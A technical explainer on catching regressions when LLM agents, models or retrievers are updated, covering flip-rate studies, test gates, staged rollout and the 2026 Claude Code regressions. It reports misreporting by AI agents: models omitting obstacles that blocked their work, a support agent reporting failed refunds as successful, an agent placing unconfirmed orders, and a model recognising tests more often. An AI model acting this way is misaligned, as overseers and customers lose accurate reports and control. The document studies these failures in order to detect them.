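Negative flips are common when developers replace one model with its successor. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 and 2.5, Qwen2.5 and 3, Llama 3 and 3.1, Mistral v0.2 and v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 and 2. It treated a sixth pair, Llama 2 and 3, separately because the newer model was much stronger. The table gives the lowest and highest results from the five main pairs.

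| Benchmark | Type of task | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Coding | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
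| MBPP | Coding | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of model pair and benchmark, but every combination contained negative flips, which are problems that the older model solved and the newer one failed. In the most extreme case, the newer Mistral model scored 1.8 points higher on MATH but failed 248 of the 449 problems that its predecessor had solved.

Not all of these flips are lost abilities. The older models got only 28% to 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Sheng and Lu took only one answer per question, at temperature zero, so their results have no baseline for how many flips to expect by chance. They cite Cacioli (2026), who samples each model repeatedly and argues that this measures changes more reliably than a single answer does.

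They mainly asked whether a team could predict which answers an update would break without checking every answer. They tried two kinds of signal. One describes a single model, such as the probability it gives its own answer. The other compares the two versions, for instance by how much lower a probability the old model gives the new model's answer than the new model does. They tested whether each signal improved on predictions made from the new model's confidence alone.

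No single signal worked best on every task. Confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and was usually sufficient for school mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, it ranked a lost answer as riskier than a kept one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the versions' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and coding, perhaps because a model can confidently write a fluent program that still contains an error. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

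These results assume that someone already knows which old answers were right, which is often not the case in live use. When Sheng and Lu dropped that assumption, confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 59% and 63%. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, in three combinations of model pair and benchmark. With the signals that compared versions, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one combination, made no difference in another and lowered it by 0.3 points in the third. Sending questions back to the old model repairs some losses but also brings back errors the new one had fixed.

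The study covers single answers from fairly small models, so its flip rates do not predict those of an agent. But its results do not justify skipping the direct comparison. The retailer could use a signal to decide which changed replies to read first, as long as it still runs both agents on tasks with known correct outcomes.

### Replacing the search tool

An agent can start to fail questions it once answered correctly, even if its model stays the same. Many agents use a retriever, software that searches a collection for passages relevant to a question. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25, a long-established word-matching method, with three newer retrievers: BGE, E5 and SPLADE. It used questions from three collections and counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results.

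In all 45 combinations of retriever, collection and number of results, the newer retrievers succeeded on more questions than BM25 but failed on some where BM25 had succeeded. When only the top result counted, they failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded. With ten results on the Natural Questions collection, E5 succeeded on 2,959 questions, compared with 1,600 for BM25, but failed on 63 where BM25 had succeeded.

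As a baseline, Irankhah and Arif also made small changes to BM25's own settings, which is much like comparing two runs of the same agent. On Natural Questions, these changes lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes, compared with 63 to 97 for the new retrievers. Most of the new retrievers' losses therefore came from replacing BM25 rather than from borderline cases that any small change would disturb.

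The researchers gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the search results for HotpotQA questions, which usually require facts from several passages. When BGE missed relevant passages that BM25 had found, the model's answer went from right to wrong in 24 of 143 cases. The model had answered the other 119 wrongly even with BM25's results, so all 24 of its correct answers in these cases became wrong. Among comparison questions where both retrievers succeeded, it lost 9 of 29 correct answers. A stronger model that made better use of BM25's passages might therefore lose more answers.

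Combining the old and new rankings reduced the damage. With the same ten-result limit, one way of merging them cut BGE's losses on Natural Questions from 97 questions to 23, though the net gain also fell from 1,177 to 873. On HotpotQA, alternating results from the two rankings reduced the losses and increased the net gain for all three retrievers. If the retailer upgrades the search behind its policy tool, it should check that the policies customers ask about most still appear in the results.

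### What to test besides the fix

The team needs several control sets, because different kinds of damage show up in different places. The retailer's might look like this:

| Control set | Cases for the retailer | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | Refunds that succeeded, are pending or went through on a second attempt | The agent says a successful refund failed |
| Regression suite | Order, delivery and policy questions the old agent handles reliably | The agent loses ordinary skills |
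| General ability | Arithmetic, long messages and instructions with several parts | The training did damage beyond support work |
| Correct answers withheld | Questions whose answers appear in the tool results | The agent says it can't confirm, or hands over, when it could have answered |
| Safety refusals | Requests for another customer's address, and harmless requests that sound similar | The agent complies when it should refuse, or refuses when it should help |

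Testing closely related behaviour matters most after a narrow fix. The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues tested had sometimes placed orders that customers had not confirmed. After a batch of fixes, it failed to place an explicitly confirmed order in roughly half the rounds from the affected period. The model judge's overall signal barely changed, and only exhaustive human review caught the problem. Paired tests like the retailer's refund tests, one where the customer confirms the order and one where they don't, would have caught it.

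*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends a separate set of tests for each kind of risk, including factual errors, harmful advice and privacy leaks. It lists instability under change as a separate risk, because a product can behave differently after the model's provider releases a new version or someone updates the documents the product searches, even if its own code hasn't changed. The retailer should therefore run its control sets after those changes too.

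One measure of honesty is not enough to detect damage to other behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These omissions are not hallucinations under the definition used here, so a team that counted only false statements could miss the change. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a separate section, under the name "blocker deception".

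OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. A company that uses the same model with its own instructions can't assume it will get the same benefit. The retailer's agent would have the equivalent fault if it stopped reporting failed refunds as successful but didn't mention them at all.

The system card also reports that both models became less resistant to jailbreaks, and that OpenAI then adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to the summary quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, is cautious about the scores that stayed the same because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. He expects test results to become more misleading over time. An unchanged score is therefore weaker evidence that behaviour in live use is unchanged.

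### How much loss to allow

Teams often release a new version if their tests show "no significant difference" from the old one. Smaller tests make this standard easier to meet, because with few enough cases, almost no loss is statistically significant.

A better rule is to state the largest acceptable loss before the comparison, and release only if the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. If the new agent loses $L$ of $n$ tasks and repairs $R$, its net loss is $(L-R)/n$, with an approximate 95% interval of

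$$\frac{L-R}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{L+R-(L-R)^2/n}}{n}.$$

The table applies a limit of 2 percentage points to three possible results (illustrative).

| Tasks | Lost | Repaired | Net loss in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Release under the 2-point limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) | No | No |
| 2,000 | 30 | 24 | 0.3 (−0.4 to 1.0) | No | Yes |
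| 10,000 | 150 | 100 | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) | Yes | Yes |

The 100-task test found no significant difference, but the new agent could be 10 points worse. The 10,000-task test found a real loss that is smaller than the chosen limit.

The number of tasks needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. If they are equally good overall but get different results on a share $\psi$ of tasks, a team that wants an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of $\delta$ needs about

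$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\psi}{\delta^2}.$$

If the old and new agents disagree on 5% of tasks, ruling out a 2-point loss takes about 980 tasks, and ruling out a 1-point loss takes about 3,900. Comparing the old agent with itself gives a first estimate of the disagreement rate $\psi$, since even identical versions disagree on some tasks.

The retailer has to use judgement to set the limit, because no formula can supply it. A two-point drop might be tolerable for questions about opening hours but not for requests for another customer's address. If the retailer sets a limit for each of its five control sets and requires the agent to pass all five, it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests as it would when searching for any improvement, because one lucky pass can't get a bad agent released. But this rule also blocks many harmless versions. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing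 each set and the sets are independent, it has only about a one-in-three chance of passing all five. The team can raise that chance by using more tasks or running each one more often.

An agent can stay within a limit on net loss and still fail tasks it used to pass. The agent that went from 900 to 915 would meet the limit easily, because its interval excludes a net loss of even 0.1 points. The team still has to break the results down by type of task and read the 25 losses.

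### A gate for each part of the agent

Zhang and colleagues built such a breakdown into a gate, an automatic check that can block a change to the software. They divided the ordering agent's code into parts, such as recognising products, deciding when to hand over to a person, and screening out unrelated requests. Each part has its own group of tests, called a slice. The suite contains 238 cases in 23 slices, and the gate works as follows:

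1. The team records how many cases in each slice the current version passes.
2. After every proposed change, software runs the suite without calling the model. A run of 225 cases takes about 2.4 seconds, whereas a single live conversation takes a median of 73.
3. If the pass rate of any slice falls, the gate blocks the change, whatever happens to the total.
4. A slice with no cases counts as "uncovered", never as 100%.

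To test the gate, the researchers disabled one part of the agent at a time. In six of the seven trials, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the rate in the matching slice fell by 25 to 91. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a slice contains $n_s$ of the suite's $N$ cases, and no other slice changes, then

$$\text{overall drop} = \frac{n_s}{N} \times \text{drop in the slice}.$$

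Disabling the screening of unrelated requests caused 4 of the 11 cases in that slice to fail, which lowered the slice's score by 36 points but the overall score by only 1.7. Disabling the seventh part, which recognises products, affected nine slices and lowered the overall score by 26 points, because many of the other parts use its output.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a slice written to test one part will fail when that part breaks. Their more useful finding is that results on most other slices didn't change, so the gate helped locate the fault. There is little evidence yet that it catches unplanned faults. When the researchers restored two real bugs from the agent's history, no slice's results changed, because none tested the affected behaviour. The slice that should have caught the failure to place confirmed orders was also empty, although the gate did list it as uncovered. The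 gate also compares each version only with the recorded one, so if the recorded behaviour was wrong, a version that repeats the mistake will pass and one that corrects it will be flagged.

Blocking every change that causes a drop works because these tests give the same result each time, but it would not work for tests that call the model. If an unchanged agent passed each of 238 cases 99% of the time, it would pass them all in only 9% of runs. The retailer should therefore let any failure block a change in the tests of ordinary code, such as whether the harness forwards the refund tool's error. For the control sets, which run the whole agent, it should use the stated limits on loss. It can add an exception for serious harm, so that a confirmed case of the new agent sending money to the wrong customer blocks the release whatever the averages are.

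### Releasing in stages

Even a good suite covers only the situations its builders thought of, so the retailer should release the new agent gradually.

In a shadow run, the new agent receives a copy of each live conversation and writes a reply that nobody sends. This tests it on current traffic without risk to customers, provided its refund tool is simulated. Like a replayed conversation, a shadow run tests little beyond the next message, because the customer responds to the old agent.

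Next, the team sends a small share of customers to the new agent. At 5% of the retailer's 1,000 weekly conversations, that is 50 a week, with two or three refund errors among them. If a new fault affected one conversation in ten, it would almost certainly appear within a week. If it affected one in a hundred, the chance would be only about 40%. This stage can catch a common fault while few customers are exposed, but it can't establish how often errors occur. The team should decide beforehand what would make it switch back, and keep the old version ready.

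To measure the difference between the old and new agents, the team needs an A/B comparison, which assigns customers at random to one or the other over the same period. Each customer should stay with one agent, since someone who asks twice about the same refund could otherwise get two different answers. Because both agents run at the same time, an outage or a holiday affects both groups and is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the fix. The team can first give both groups the old agent for a week to check that the assignment and logging don't create a difference by themselves.

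With an equal split, each agent would meet about 25 refund errors a week, so two weeks would supply the 40 or so needed to detect the expected fall in false reports. Ruling out harm takes longer, so a team that stops as soon as the benefit is clear will often know much less about the damage. If 4% of conversations contain some other fault, the team would need to check about 1,500 conversations per agent to show that this share hasn't risen by more than 2 points, which takes three weeks.

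After the full release, the team repeats its earlier measurement in the same way. If a check in code now blocks false refund messages, the team should count the false messages the agent writes as well as those that reach customers, because the check could block every false message even as the agent writes more of them.

### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse for many users, and the company's tests did not prevent it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what happened in unusual detail. The changes also affected two related products, but not the API that developers use to access the models directly.

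On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits for most tasks. The tests had therefore detected the loss, and Anthropic judged it worth accepting. Users disagreed, and Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change. Most people still kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

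The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save users money when they returned to an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

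The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the software displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, with the related code for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

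On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, and added a prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regressions. When it investigated the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

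In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that evaluation had or how many other evaluations it ran, so the drop could partly be chance, though this is less likely because it appeared in both models. Withdrawing one sentence was also easy, so it made sense to act on imperfect evidence. A drop this small could easily go undetected in a suite with far fewer than the 1,000 questions that Miller suggests. The retailer could make the same mistake by telling its agent to keep replies short, if the agent then leaves out the sentence saying that the refund failed.

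The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty in August and early September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's replies and the first reports looked like normal variation. Complaints can therefore warn a team of damage, but they need a baseline too. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the 2026 faults.

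The company now plans to run a broad suite of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to test the effect of each line. More of its staff will use the exact public version. It will also gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before wider release.

These measures address the failures Anthropic found, but a gradual rollout could still miss a bug like the one in idle sessions if the company looked only at the average success rate. Suppose 5% of sessions had been idle for an hour and the bug lowered their success rate by 20 points. The overall rate would fall by only 1 point. To find the fault quickly, the team would have to compare idle sessions separately, or run tests that leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it.
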